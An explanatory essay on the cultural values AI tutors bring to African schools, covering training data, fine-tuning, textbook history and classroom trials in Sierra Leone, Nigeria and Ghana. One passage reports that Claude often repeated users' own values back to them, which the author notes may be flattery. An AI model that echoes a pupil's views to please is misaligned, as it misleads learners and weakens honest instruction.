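# The values and assumptions AI tutors bring to African classrooms

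## What an AI tutor's worldview is and where it comes from

An AI tutor is a program that answers pupils' questions, explains lessons and comments on their work in everyday language. Most AI tutors in African schools run on a large language model, a system that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and most of those models come from American companies. Some tutors already operate nationally. Ghana's Ministry of Education launched AI applications for senior high school subjects in 2025, and *GenAITEd Ghana* (2026), a study of a chatbot for teacher education, reports that they reach over 68,000 teachers and 1.4 million students.

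An AI tutor's worldview is what it treats as normal, true, admirable or worth mentioning in its answers. The term does not imply that the software holds beliefs. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach in *Values in the Wild*, a study of conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by the American company Anthropic. They defined a value as any consideration about what is good or right that appeared to shape a response, and made no claim about the model's inner nature.

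A pupil in Tamale, in northern Ghana, might ask an AI tutor, "What do developing countries need?" One answer lists foreign investment, honest government and better schools. Another starts with debt relief, fairer prices for cocoa and gold, and factories that process both at home. A Ghanaian economist could defend either, but the two answers reflect different views of what causes poverty, who has to act and what a country should aim for. An answer about what "they" need also treats the pupil as someone who lives elsewhere. Even a longer answer that covers everything has to put something first. A tutor that dates Ghana's independence to 1967 instead of 1957 is wrong, but even with the facts right, the model still has many choices to make about how to answer.

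### Knowledge, values, norms and portrayal

Discussions of culture and AI often confuse four things that should be tested separately. One is cultural knowledge, which means knowing what a group does and believes. A pupil in Kumasi might ask which weekday goes with the Akan name Kofi, and the question has one correct answer, Friday. A model can have this knowledge without favouring the people it concerns.

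Values concern what matters more. Huang and colleagues give the example of a student who wants career advice. Answering means weighing financial security, personal fulfilment and the family's expectations, and facts alone don't determine their order. If an aunt paid a Nairobi school-leaver's fees, a tutor that immediately advises "follow your passion" has put personal fulfilment first without saying so. Teachers' priorities differ too. For *Exploring Cross-Cultural Perspectives on AI Education*, Adejoro, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) asked twelve middle-school teachers in Nigeria and the United States to interpret pupils' essays about AI. The American teachers focused on personal development and future careers, while the Nigerian teachers focused on family, community well-being and practical social problems. Twelve teachers are too few to represent two countries, but a tutor giving career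 advice would have to deal with differences of this kind.

A norm is a rule about what people in a group should or must not do. *Cultural Compass* (Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) points out that the word is also used more loosely for a group's average behaviour, which can differ from the rule. *AfriNORM* (Gali, Belay and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, for comparing models), describes a Yoruba scene in which Ade is sitting down when an elder enters the room. Ade must greet first, regardless of who is entering and who is seated. If a pupil in Ibadan asks for a sample dialogue and the tutor has Ade wait for the elder to speak, the tutor has the norm wrong, even if plenty of teenagers do wait. Gali and colleagues stress that departing from a habit is awkward, while breaking a norm can give deep offence or lead to exclusion.

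Portrayal is how a group of people appears in an answer, such as a paragraph that a tutor writes for a geography poster. Africa No Filter, a media advocacy organisation, put questions such as "Is Africa civilized?" to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta's chatbot. *What AI chatbots really think about Africa*, an opinion piece by its director, Makura (2025), reports that the chatbots rejected the crudest stereotypes but still fell back on poverty, instability and disease. The piece gives no counts, but *SAFARI* (2026) does, using stereotypes collected in several African countries. In English, six leading models from 2024 and 2025 endorsed between 19 and 36 per cent of the Kenyan stereotypes and between 3 and 16 per cent of the South African ones. The rate sometimes depended on the language. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, endorsed 14 per cent of the Ghanaian stereotypes in English and 30 per cent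 in Akan. Many of the stereotypes concern particular ethnic groups, such as the Ewe in Ghana or the Kamba in Kenya, so a tutor can harm a Ghanaian pupil by repeating a prejudice that circulates in Ghana, not only one imported from America.

Good results on one of the four do not guarantee good results on another. In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) tested three openly available models on 9,261 everyday situations from 75 countries. Given the country and two options, the models picked the locally documented behaviour 76 to 87 per cent of the time. When they wrote advice freely, only 58 to 75 per cent of their answers fitted that behaviour. Pupils usually ask questions without listing options, so multiple-choice scores probably overstate how well a tutor's answers will fit the local culture. These scores also measure only part of cultural alignment, which is how closely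 a model's answers match the values, norms or knowledge of a named group of people.

### Surface localisation

The easiest way to adapt a lesson is surface localisation, which changes names, foods, currency or places but leaves the explanations and judgements as they were. In an American word problem, for example, Emily gets a $10 allowance each week for doing chores and saves $4 of it. Students are asked how long she will need to save for a $60 bicycle, and why she should refuse when her brother asks for a loan. In a Ghanaian version, Ama gets 50 cedis a week, saves 20, and wants a second-hand bicycle for 300. The answer is still fifteen weeks, but Ama's parents also still pay her for housework, she still saves alone, and the lesson still presents refusing her brother as good sense.

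A deeper revision might use a rotating savings club, which many Ghanaians know as *susu*. Six friends each pay in 50 cedis a week and take turns collecting the 300. If Ama's turn comes in week four, she has paid in 200 and receives 300, so she owes the group 100. This changes the arithmetic, because the problem is now about credit and obligation as well as saving. This version is not necessarily better, because some children in Accra do get pocket money, and a pupil who has never heard of a savings club needs an explanation first.

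*Do Large Language Models Truly Understand Cross-cultural Differences?* (2025) uses two older images for the same contrast. One compares culture to an iceberg, with visible customs above the water and implicit meanings below, and the other to an onion, with symbols and rituals in the outer layers and values at the core. The outer layers still matter in teaching. A Nepalese study, *Assessing the Pedagogical Readiness of Large Language Models as AI Tutors* (2026), argues that a tutor that explains general ideas through baseball makes it harder for pupils to connect new material with what they already know.

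### How a model acquires its defaults

A developer first pretrains the model by having it predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection, much of it from the web. The model is then more likely to describe ways of life that appear often in that text. In *Against 'softmaxing' culture*, Mwesigwa (2025) warns that people mistake what is statistically probable for what is culturally appropriate.

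African sources make up little of this text. In the pages that the web archive Common Crawl collected in 2026, African country domains such as .ng and .ke account for 0.61 per cent and European ones for 29.70 per cent, according to Common Crawl's *by year and continent*. These figures are rough because another 45 per cent of pages are on .com and .net, which have no location. A Lagos newspaper on a .com address does not count as African, and most American sites are left out of the count too. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) found that African languages supply under 0.5 per cent of FineWeb2, a web collection of over four billion documents in languages other than English. *Africa-Papers* (2026) argues that Western web text shows Africa disproportionately through crisis reporting, humanitarian appeals and conflict.

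One likely result is the Western default, an answer based on European or North American life when nothing in the question calls for it. Arif and colleagues measured something close to this. When the question named no country, the models' free answers fitted the documented norms of five English-speaking countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) 22 to 26 percentage points more often than those of the other countries. Naming the United States also changed the models' internal state less than naming any other country, which may mean that it was already the default. One of the three models, Qwen, comes from the Chinese company Alibaba, which suggests that the pattern does not depend only on the maker's nationality. All three models are fairly small, and the test cannot separate the effect of pretraining from that of later training stages.

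Those later stages turn a text predictor into an assistant. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of texts, usually example questions with good answers. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same small Llama model on two popular sets of examples and then asked it about immigration. Real chatbot conversations raised the probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points. Machine-written tasks left that probability almost unchanged but raised support for immigration by 15 points. Neither set was a statement about immigration policy, and a developer could easily have picked either for other reasons.

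Next, human raters compare two answers to a question, and the developer trains the model towards the kind they prefer. Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026) observe in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* that alignment research has mostly aimed to predict one shared preference among raters from certain regions. But Bhatia and colleagues found that standard rating data rarely changed the values that fine-tuning had set, so the raters' nationality may not be the main source of a tutor's values. The ratings had little effect because the preferred and rejected answers tended to express nearly the same values. Ratings did change values when the researchers built pairs of answers that clearly disagreed.

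*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested training examples that do take sides. It mixed the majority opinions of paired American groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, in proportions from 0 to 100 per cent. On questions that the training had covered, the models favoured the larger side more strongly than the mixture did. This is untested with, say, Kenyan and American opinions, but the method doesn't depend on the groups being American. Recruiting more varied raters may not be enough either. *Hidden Consensus* (2026), which deals with Malaysia, points out that a diverse panel still produces a single standard if the developer averages its disagreements into one score.

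The school, ministry or company that builds a tutor usually has no part in any of this. It shapes the tutor mainly through the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the pupil types anything, such as instructions to follow the Ghanaian syllabus, use cedis and not give away the answer. A system prompt may include a persona prompt, which tells the model to answer as a certain kind of person, such as a Kenyan or a married woman from Imo State in Nigeria. Researchers with access to a model's internals can also use steering, which means adding a direction to its internal activations while it generates text.

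Naming the country in the prompt helped in the tests by Arif and colleagues, cutting the advantage of the English-speaking countries to between 7 and 9 points. But the models also followed false instructions. When the prompt named a country and misstated one of its norms, the share of fitting answers fell to between 16 and 43 per cent, lower than with no cultural information. The models often failed on questions that they had answered correctly when given only the country's name. A careless sentence about "Ghanaian culture" in a system prompt could therefore do more harm than saying nothing about culture. A vague sentence risks a pan-African generalisation, in which an answer replaces one community's practice with a stereotype about the whole continent. Models already tend to understate cultural differences. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in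 everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four models' estimates with survey ratings from 90 societies and found that the models severely underestimated how far the societies differ.

Finally, the values an AI tutor expresses depend partly on what the pupil says. Huang and colleagues studied Claude conversations from February 2025 and found that in about a fifth of its supportive exchanges, the model repeated a value the user had expressed. This may be tact or flattery, and those models are several generations old. Still, a pupil who mentions wanting to make her parents proud will probably hear more about family than a classmate who does not.

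### The learners

No single adjustment would suit all African pupils. The continent has over 2,000 languages. Much teaching, especially after the early years, is in English in Ghana and Nigeria, in French in Senegal and Côte d'Ivoire, and in Portuguese in Angola and Mozambique, while Tanzania teaches primary school in Swahili. Ministries set national curricula, and pupils' progress to the next stage of school depends on examinations. The West African Examinations Council serves Ghana, Nigeria, Sierra Leone, Liberia and The Gambia. If a tutor teaches a pupil something outside the marking scheme, the pupil may lose a place at the next stage, even if what the tutor taught fits local life well.

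Differences within a country can be as wide as those between countries. *MzansiText and MzansiLM* (2026), a project to build a language model for South Africa, had to cover eleven official written languages. Pupils who share a language can still differ in religion, income and whether they live in a city or a village. Côte d'Ivoire's education minister, Mariatou Koné, seemed to have such differences in mind when she asked for tools "adapted to the African context, to the Ivorian context" in the United Nations' *African schools gear up for the AI revolution*.

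### The decolonial argument and the reply to it

The best-known critique of foreign schooling in Africa is *Decolonising the Mind* (1986), by the Kenyan novelist Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o. He argued that a language carries a people's history and values as well as letting them communicate. In his view, a child who speaks Gikuyu at home but learns in English comes to separate serious thought from home, and to see home as outsiders see it. Ngũgĩ called this colonial alienation. On this view, an AI tutor that explains Kenyan history in English, drawing mostly on foreign text, continues the problem even if all its dates are correct.

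Sabelo Ndlovu-Gatsheni, a Zimbabwean historian, shifts the argument from language to authority. *Epistemic Freedom in Africa* (2018) defends the right of Africans to think, theorise and interpret the world from where they are. Adding African facts to a model would not satisfy this demand if people elsewhere still decided which questions matter and what counts as a good explanation. In *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020), the technologist Sabelo Mhlambi traces much of AI to a Western tradition that locates personhood in individual reason. He contrasts this with Ubuntu, a southern African ethic in which people become persons through other people. A tutor based on the Western view treats learning as one pupil's private progress, while one based on Ubuntu might ask whom the pupil could help.

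The reply comes largely from other Africans. The Nigerian novelist Chinua Achebe held in the 1960s that writers could adapt English to express African experience, so the language of a lesson need not determine its outlook. Paulin Hountondji, a philosopher from Benin, attacked the assumption that all Africans share one system of thought. His criticism applies to some well-meant research on AI. Adejoro and colleagues, for example, use Ubuntu, a southern African concept, to frame the views of teachers in Nigeria. The Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu, whom Mwesigwa discusses, argued that people of different cultures could not communicate at all without some cultural universals. Mwesigwa concludes that evaluators should ask when a culture matters instead of what it is. For example, it matters a great deal in a question about marriage but little in one about photosynthesis.

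Science, national curricula and human rights are also African choices, and calling them Western ignores that. For example, the African Union's protocol on women's rights, which its members adopted in Maputo in 2003, sets eighteen as the minimum age for marriage. Some families in Mozambique would still call it a foreign idea if a tutor told their fifteen-year-old that nobody should marry before eighteen. Relatives, a church, a women's organisation and the state may all claim to speak for African values here, and they will not agree. Researchers who compare tutors with values surveys have to decide which of these groups a tutor should match.

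The reply is a convincing argument against any single African standard for tutors, but a weaker one against Ndlovu-Gatsheni's point about who decides. Ghana's curriculum is a Ghanaian choice, whatever its origins, because Ghanaian officials wrote it and can rewrite it. Nobody in Accra chose the example answers that set a model's tone, and although a ministry can read a textbook before approving it, it cannot read answers that a model has not yet written.

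## Imported textbooks and what they changed

Christian missions ran most of the schools in Britain's African colonies and brought their textbooks from home. Secondary pupils in Kenya and the Gold Coast (now Ghana) sat exams set in Cambridge, so schools that wanted good results taught from books that followed a British syllabus. In French West Africa the colonial government ran more of the schools itself and required lessons in French.

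Some of these books were entirely foreign. In *Decolonising the Mind*, Ngũgĩ recalls reading simplified Dickens and Stevenson at school in Kenya, where Oliver Twist and Jim Hawkins replaced Hare and Leopard from the stories he had heard at home. Europeans also wrote schoolbooks about African life. Around 1930 a French publisher brought out *Mamadou et Bineta*, a series of readers for West African schools by a French teacher, André Davesne. Its title characters have West African names, and its passages cover village life, farming and hygiene. A Frenchman had thus decided what West African children should read about their own villages, and they read it in French. Schools in several countries kept using the series for decades after independence.

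The new governments had little time to replace such books because school populations were growing so fast. *Many Children Left Behind?* (Glewwe, Kremer and Moulin, 2007) reports that Kenya's primary enrolment rate rose from 47 per cent in 1960, shortly before independence, to 90 per cent in 1980. British publishers such as Longman and Macmillan already had authors, editors and distributors, and opened branches or joint ventures in several of the new states. Kenya founded a state publisher, the Jomo Kenyatta Foundation, in 1966.

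Kenyan textbooks replaced English history and geography with Kenyan history and geography, and their pictures now showed Kenyan children. But English remained the teaching language from grade four, although it was most pupils' third language. Glewwe and colleagues argue that the curriculum still suited the children of educated parents best. In their view, Tanzania's choice of Swahili for primary schools may have made basic literacy easier for poorer children, but it narrowed the opportunities of those who stayed in education longer.

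It is hard to say how many of today's textbooks are local, but one large collection gives some idea. For *Sexist textbooks*, Crawfurd and colleagues (2024) visited every education ministry's website between September 2020 and February 2022, downloaded the English-language learning materials and added some from other sites. Fourteen of the 34 countries covered are African. Government bodies published almost all the books from outside Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. This partly reflects the method, since a ministry is more likely to post its own books than a London publisher's, and a government imprint does not show who drafted the text. Foreign funding is also still common, with at least some books in eleven of the fourteen African countries acknowledging a foreign donor.

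### Bias in national textbooks

A locally published book can still be unfair to some of its readers. Crawfurd and colleagues used a computer to search 1,255 books, containing 37.2 million words, for 68 male nouns and pronouns and 68 female ones, such as "he", "she", "man" and "woman". The male words appeared 178,142 times and the female words 82,113 times. Male words outnumbered female words in 28 of the 34 countries. In the four countries with the lowest share of female words, including South Sudan, fewer than a third of the gendered words were female after adjusting for each book's subject, grade and length.

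The researchers also used software that analyzes sentence grammar to find which adjectives and verbs went with each sex. "Powerful" and "wise" mostly described men, and this skew was stronger in the books from sub-Saharan Africa than in those from the three rich countries. The African books also paired "cook" with women more often, but they linked work less strongly with men than the rich countries' books did.

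The collection is not a representative sample of what pupils read, and it leaves out books in French, Arabic, Portuguese and Swahili. The method also misreads some sentences, counting "He went to the doctor", for example, as a mention of a male doctor. The twofold gap between male and female words is too large for such errors to explain, but smaller differences between countries deserve more caution.

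Among low- and middle-income countries, those with donor-funded books had a somewhat higher share of female words, though still well short of an even balance. Female words were also more common in countries that gave women stronger legal rights. The study does not show whether inequality in a society leads to unequal books or the books help sustain the inequality. A developer who tried to correct an AI tutor by fine-tuning it on a country's approved textbooks would probably make it fit the syllabus better, but the tutor might also describe fewer women as powerful.

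Word counts are less useful for history textbooks, where much depends on how an author arranges the story. Holmén (2011), in *Nation-Building in Kenyan Secondary School Textbooks*, found that Kenyan authors presented African nationalism as unifying and liberating, and European nationalism as aggressive and oppressive. They treated the Kenyan nation as something Kenyans still had to build but took the country's tribes for granted, although research suggests that many tribal identities are also fairly recent. Holmén concluded that the books did more to strengthen tribal identity than national identity, even though national unity was the main stated goal of teaching history. This was a content analysis, so it cannot show how pupils interpreted the books.

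### A trial of textbooks in Kenya

The best-known experiment on African textbooks addressed the simpler question of whether pupils learn more when they have them. Late in 1995, education officials chose 100 of the 333 primary schools in Busia and Teso, two districts of western Kenya, for a programme funded by a Dutch charity. Glewwe and colleagues divided the 100 schools into four groups by taking every fourth name from a list. One group of 25 schools received the official government textbooks at the start of 1996, and the others served as a comparison until their turn for help. Before the programme, four in five pupils were in classes with less than one school-owned English textbook for every twenty children. The programme supplied three English books for every five pupils in grades 3 to 7, one mathematics book for every two pupils in some grades, and science books for grade 8.

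After a year, average scores in the textbook schools were 0.02 standard deviations higher, too small a difference to distinguish from zero. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread, and a gain of 0.1 moves a pupil from the middle of the group to the 54th percentile.) The most precise of the study's three methods ruled out an average gain of 0.07 or more. But the effect varied widely with pupils' scores before the programme. From the weakest fifth of pupils to the strongest, the estimated effects were −0.05, −0.02, 0.03, 0.14 and 0.22, and only those for the top two fifths were statistically distinguishable from zero. Pupils in grade 8, whom many schools had already selected for their results, also became more likely to enter secondary school, with 43 per cent doing so compared with 38 per cent in the comparison schools.

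Language was part of the explanation. When the researchers asked the middle-ranked pupil in each class to read from the English textbook for that grade, only 16 per cent could do so in grade 3 and 28 per cent in grade 4, compared with 67 per cent in grade 5 and over 90 per cent in the higher grades. But average scores did not rise in grades 6 to 8 either, so reading difficulties cannot explain the whole result. Glewwe and colleagues attribute the rest to the level of the curriculum. Pupils and teachers each missed about a fifth of school days, so many classes fell behind, while the textbooks assumed that everyone had mastered the previous year's work. A separate Kenyan trial that they cite supports this view, because weaker pupils in it learned more when schools grouped them with others at a similar level, presumably because teachers could start from what the class already knew.

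The trial measured test scores, not beliefs, and compared pupils who had Kenya's official books with pupils who mostly had none, so it does not show how imported content affected pupils. It does show that Kenyan pictures and place names did little on their own for pupils in Busia who could not follow the English.

### Whether school materials change beliefs

In her 2009 talk *The Danger of a Single Story*, the Nigerian novelist Chimamanda Ngozi Adichie recalled growing up in Nigeria on British and American children's books. When she began to write stories, her characters were white and blue-eyed, played in the snow and ate apples. Her memory is evidence of what she thought belonged in a story, but not of how many other children had the same experience or whether the books also changed what she believed about the world outside them.

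Measuring a change in belief requires two groups of similar pupils who studied different content, and a textbook reform in China created such groups. Between 2004 and 2010 the government introduced new politics textbooks for senior high schools, with the declared aim of shaping pupils' outlook. Provinces switched in different years, and only pupils starting senior high school got the new books. *Curriculum and Ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) uses a survey of nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University from 29 provinces. It compares students from the same province who started high school before and after the switch, then subtracts the difference between the same year groups in provinces that had not switched. This removes the effects of lasting differences between provinces and of changes that affected the whole country.

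Students who had used the new books trusted government officials more, saw China as more democratic and were more sceptical of free markets, all in line with the government's aims. These attitudes shifted by about 10 to 20 per cent of a standard deviation. Cantoni and colleagues also estimated persuasion rates, the share of people without a given view who adopted it because of the new curriculum. The median rate was 8 per cent, and the rate was over 20 per cent for more than a quarter of the questions. Trust in banks, foreign investors and other people did not change, so the books had not made students more trusting in general.

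The government did not get everything it wanted. Students' sense of being Chinese, and their view of China as a country of many ethnic groups, changed too little to distinguish from chance. Support for protecting the environment, if anything, fell, perhaps because students saw such protection as a threat to economic growth, which the government also wanted. Students' reported political behaviour, such as voting, did not clearly change.

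The setting makes it hard to know how far these results apply elsewhere. The college entrance examination tested the politics material, so pupils had a strong reason to study it. However, science students showed similar shifts on most questions, even though that part of the examination mattered less for them. Students who reach Peking University have probably learned their textbooks unusually well, which would make the effects larger for them than for other pupils. But the university also has a reputation for liberal views, so its students may have been harder to persuade than most.

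The closest African case comes from Tanzania. From 1970 to 1981, Julius Nyerere's government pursued a policy called Ujamaa, roughly "familyhood", which moved most of the rural population into planned villages and gave their children a new political education at school. *State Building in a Diverse Society* (Carlitz, Morjaria and colleagues, 2024) compared people who had been of primary school age in those years with people slightly too old or too young, in districts with more and less resettlement. About two decades after the policy ended, those who had been of school age identified more strongly with Tanzania, as opposed to their ethnic group. The effect was 0.23 standard deviations for each standard deviation of extra resettlement in their district.

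Carlitz and colleagues attribute this mainly to what schools taught. The effect appeared only among people who had attended primary school during the policy, with little sign of it among pupils who started school after the policy ended. This is good evidence, but it cannot isolate the effect of the curriculum, because the same children had also seen the state move their families and replace traditional leaders with officials. The lessons might have had less influence without those changes. Although people exposed to the policy had a stronger national identity, they were no more trusting of other ethnic groups in general, and they demanded less democratic accountability from the government.

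More schooling does not always have this effect. In 2001 a scholarship competition for girls began in 34 primary schools in Busia, Kenya, with another 35 schools as a comparison group. It raised test scores and secondary school attendance, including among girls who had little chance of winning. *Education as Liberation?* (Friedman, Kremer and colleagues, 2016) draws on interviews with 1,387 of the young women from both groups four to five years later. On a scale from zero to one, support for the statement that men may beat wives and children who misbehave averaged 0.25 in the comparison group and was 0.07 lower in the scholarship group. The programme did not weaken ethnic identity, and it strengthened it among women interviewed before the 2007 election year. About one in ten women in the comparison group did not call their ethnicity "very important", and the programme cut that share by roughly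 40 per cent.

Kenya's curriculum officially promotes national unity, and Friedman and colleagues quote a first-year secondary textbook in which citizens are asked to put the country above "race, tribe, religion or parochialism". Holmén's reading of Kenyan history books suggests one possible reason why such passages failed, but nobody has tested it. The girls in the scholarship schools got more education than the others but studied from the same books, so the trial cannot show which part of school life affected their views. They may have learned as much from classmates, teachers and newspapers as from any lesson on citizenship.

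Together, these studies make it likely that teaching materials can change some beliefs. In a smaller experiment in Bangladesh, which Crawfurd and colleagues cite, children who received stories designed to treat the sexes equally became more likely to agree that boys and girls should both do chores and play football. But the Chinese and Tanzanian changes were deliberate, lasted for years and had the state's full backing. None of this research compared African pupils who used a European book with similar pupils who used a local one. The evidence that imported books changed what African children believed is still mainly the testimony of people such as Ngũgĩ and Adichie.

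### How an AI tutor differs from a book

Cantoni and colleagues could study a curriculum because everyone in a year group had read the same text. About 94 per cent of their students picked out the cover of the book that the researchers expected them to have used. They could also count words, and found that "election" appeared twice in the old politics books and 120 times in the new ones. An AI tutor has no shared text, so two pupils in Enugu who ask it what caused the Nigerian civil war may get different accounts, depending on how they phrased the question, what they had asked before and chance. Repeating the Chinese study with tutors would require records of the conversations, the date and version of the model, and a group of similar pupils who used a different tutor or none.

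Books are not always easy to inspect either. The Center for Global Development, in its summary of the work on gender, complains that many donor-funded and publicly funded textbooks are not freely available, and the research was possible only because ministries put so much material online during the pandemic. In one respect a tutor is easier to examine, because a researcher in Nairobi with a small budget can ask it the same question a thousand times, then change one word and ask again. But the answers are only a sample of what the tutor might write, and the researcher learns little from them about what it wrote to a particular child.

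Approval is a bigger problem. A ministry that approves a textbook knows that its pages will stay the same until the next edition, and schools notice when a new edition arrives. During the Kenyan trial, modest curriculum changes led to new editions of some books in 1997, and the researchers suspect that some teachers then stopped using the old copies. But a company can replace the model behind an AI tutor overnight in every school, and the screen may look exactly the same, so an official who approved the tutor in January cannot assume that the approval still applies in June.

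The Kenyan finding about language applies only partly to AI tutors, because a tutor can respond to the pupil. A child who doesn't understand a paragraph can ask for shorter sentences, an easier example or an explanation in Swahili, so a good tutor could help the pupils the textbooks left behind. But the child must be able to read the answer and recognise what they don't understand. Stronger pupils also gained more in a classroom trial in Sierra Leone, so answering questions does not solve the problem by itself.

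The effect sizes from China and Tanzania do not carry over to AI tutors. Those pupils spent years with a single message, and in China an examination rewarded them for knowing it. A pupil may use an AI tutor for only twenty minutes a week, mostly for algebra. But a tutor can reply to a pupil's objection and adapt its argument to that pupil, perhaps with no teacher listening who could disagree. It may also push pupils in different directions, whereas a textbook gives the whole class the same view. If tutors repeat pupils' own values back to them, as Huang and colleagues saw Claude do with some users, one child's confidence in tradition and another's impatience with it could both grow without changing the class average in a survey.

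Two findings do apply to tutors, because they don't depend on the form of the material. First, a writer's intentions don't reliably predict the effect on readers, as the Chinese government learned from its lessons on the environment. A developer who instructs a tutor to encourage national unity in Kenya would have to survey Kenyan pupils before and after they used it to find out whether it had done so. Second, supplying material doesn't ensure that pupils use it. In the second year of the Kenyan trial, observers saw textbooks in use in 62 per cent of the lessons they visited in schools that had received them, compared with 46 per cent in the comparison schools. Similarly, the figure of 1.4 million students reached by Ghana's AI applications doesn't show how much each student uses them, since a pupil who logged in once counts as much as one who asks the tutor for advice every evening.

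## Classroom trials in Sierra Leone, Nigeria and Ghana

Trials in three West African countries have compared pupils who used an AI tutor with similar pupils who did not. The most recent ran from October to December 2025 in Port Loko District, Sierra Leone, where classes studied mathematics with Gemini, Google's chatbot. In June and July 2024, a World Bank team ran after-school English sessions with Microsoft's Copilot in Benin City, in Nigeria's Edo State. The earliest trial, from February to August 2023, gave pupils in Ghana an hour a week with Rori, a mathematics tutor on WhatsApp. In all three, the pupils with the tutor learned more. The researchers set out to measure learning, but their reports also include some information about how the tutors fitted local life.

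### What the tutors did in lessons

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), the technical report on the Sierra Leone trial, describes a lesson in four steps. The teacher introduced the topic and checked what pupils already knew. Pupils then worked on it with Gemini in pairs. One typed while the other took notes and helped to think, and they swapped roles in the next lesson. The class then discussed what it had learned, and the teacher summed up. Gemini ran in a mode called Guided Learning, which Google designed to lead pupils towards an answer instead of supplying it. By Google's count, 76.4 per cent of the tutor's messages asked a question to help the pupil take the next step, and 2.1 per cent gave a solution outright.

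The pupils used the ordinary Gemini app, so local adaptation depended on the teachers. In a one-day training course, the teachers learned to write opening prompts for pupils to type, and to mention the grade and the Sierra Leonean setting in them. Google did not test whether this changed the answers. Pupils seem to have worked mostly in English, which many of them found hard to read and write. But one teacher described a lesson on the laws of indices in which Gemini apparently offered to switch to Krio, the country's most widely spoken language, and did so when the pupil agreed. The teacher was so surprised that they photographed the screen and called over the trial's monitor.

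The World Bank team adapted its tutor more deliberately. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) describes twelve 90-minute sessions based on Nigeria's English syllabus for the first year of senior secondary school. The tutor was Copilot, which was free to use and then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Teachers gave each pair of pupils an opening prompt that told the model to act as a tutor, then let them continue as they liked. The team wrote these prompts to suit southern Nigeria, with familiar names and customs, but the region is home to Edo, Igbo, Yoruba, Ijaw and many other communities, so the prompts still left many choices to the model.

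In the World Bank blog post *From chalkboards to chatbots in Nigeria*, programme team members credit the prompts with producing locally relevant examples. They may well be right, but the trial cannot show what the prompts added because no group of pupils used Copilot without them.

Rising Academies, a network of schools, built Rori around more than 500 short lessons, according to *Effective and Scalable Math Support* (Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues, 2024). The lessons follow the Global Proficiency Framework, an international set of standards for what pupils should know in each grade. Each lesson gives a brief explanation and then practice questions, and a pupil who struggles gets a hint followed by a worked solution. Language models help Rori interpret what pupils type and talk with them about their goals. Much of what a pupil saw in 2023 therefore probably resembled a textbook more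 than a conversation with Gemini, and an official in Accra could have read most of it in advance.

### How much pupils learned

In Sierra Leone, Google and its partner Fab AI randomly chose half of 48 mathematics classes to use Gemini in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. They randomised separately within each school and grade. The trial covered 1,763 pupils, and the main estimate uses the 1,423 who took tests both before and after it. Pupils in the Gemini classes scored 0.258 standard deviations higher, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to the 60th percentile. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be very small or very large. Google was evaluating its own product, but a separate company, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which classes had used Gemini.

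Stronger pupils gained more. The estimates imply a gain of about 0.45 standard deviations for a pupil who started one standard deviation above the middle, and 0.06 for one who started the same distance below. The whole gain came from grade 8, while grade 7 pupils did slightly worse with Gemini than without it. In the Kenyan trial, stronger pupils also gained most from textbooks, partly because weaker pupils could not read the English. In Sierra Leone, eleven teachers named weak literacy as an obstacle, but pupils' reading scores before the trial did not predict who benefited.

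The Edo programme chose pupils by lottery from 1,328 volunteers in nine public schools. Those who won a place scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a final test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI, and 0.24 higher on the English part. They also scored 0.21 higher on the regular school English exam, which covered the whole year's work. Here too, pupils with better earlier marks gained more, as did those from better-off homes.

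Missing test scores and the lack of extra lessons for the comparison group make the Edo trial's results less certain. Only 64 per cent of the lottery's winners and 50 per cent of its losers took the final test. When De Simone and colleagues corrected for this, the English effect stayed between 0.20 and 0.24. But when they left out Idia College, which supplied a third of the sample, the effect on the whole test fell from 0.31 to 0.16. Because the lottery's losers had no extra lessons, the result reflects eighteen more hours of study and a teacher's help as well as Copilot.

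In Ghana, the researchers randomly assigned five Rising Academies schools to use Rori and six to continue as before. Among the 477 pupils who took the same 35-question test in February and August 2023, those with Rori improved by 5.1 marks and the others by 2.1, an effect of 0.36 standard deviations. The result is less certain than it looks because the analysis treated each pupil as a separate case, even though whole schools were randomly assigned and one excellent teacher or disrupted term can affect a whole school. Rising Academies also built the tutor and ran all the schools. J-PAL's *Scaling AI-Powered Math Tutoring Across Diverse Educational Contexts* describes a planned trial that would be a better test, with 45 schools of different types and about 8,100 pupils.

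The Ghanaian and Nigerian results are also old by the standards of this technology. Even during the Sierra Leone trial, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three weeks.

### What the trials recorded about culture

None of the three trials scored the tutor's examples, values or cultural fit, or reported measuring whether pupils' beliefs changed. The Ghanaian trial used a single mathematics test. In Edo, monitors recorded attendance, power cuts and how engaged pupils were, but De Simone and colleagues left a closer study of the conversations to later research.

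Google removed personal details from the 7,421 conversations, which contain 113,344 messages, and kept them. Another Gemini model classified them by whether they stayed on topic, what the pupils were trying to achieve, and whether the tutor asked questions or gave solutions. Google did not classify them by whether the word problems used dollars or leones, or by whose lives the problems described, though someone could still do this with the saved conversations.

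The best evidence on cultural fit is a remark by one teacher in a focus group. The teacher asks the class to clap when a child answers correctly. Gemini instead wrote "Exactly!", and the teacher had to explain to the pupils, who asked what that meant, that they were being congratulated. Google labelled the remark "Gemini responses fall short of cultural expectations", one of 43 labels it used for teachers' comments. The pupils' confusion may have been as much a problem of English vocabulary as of culture.

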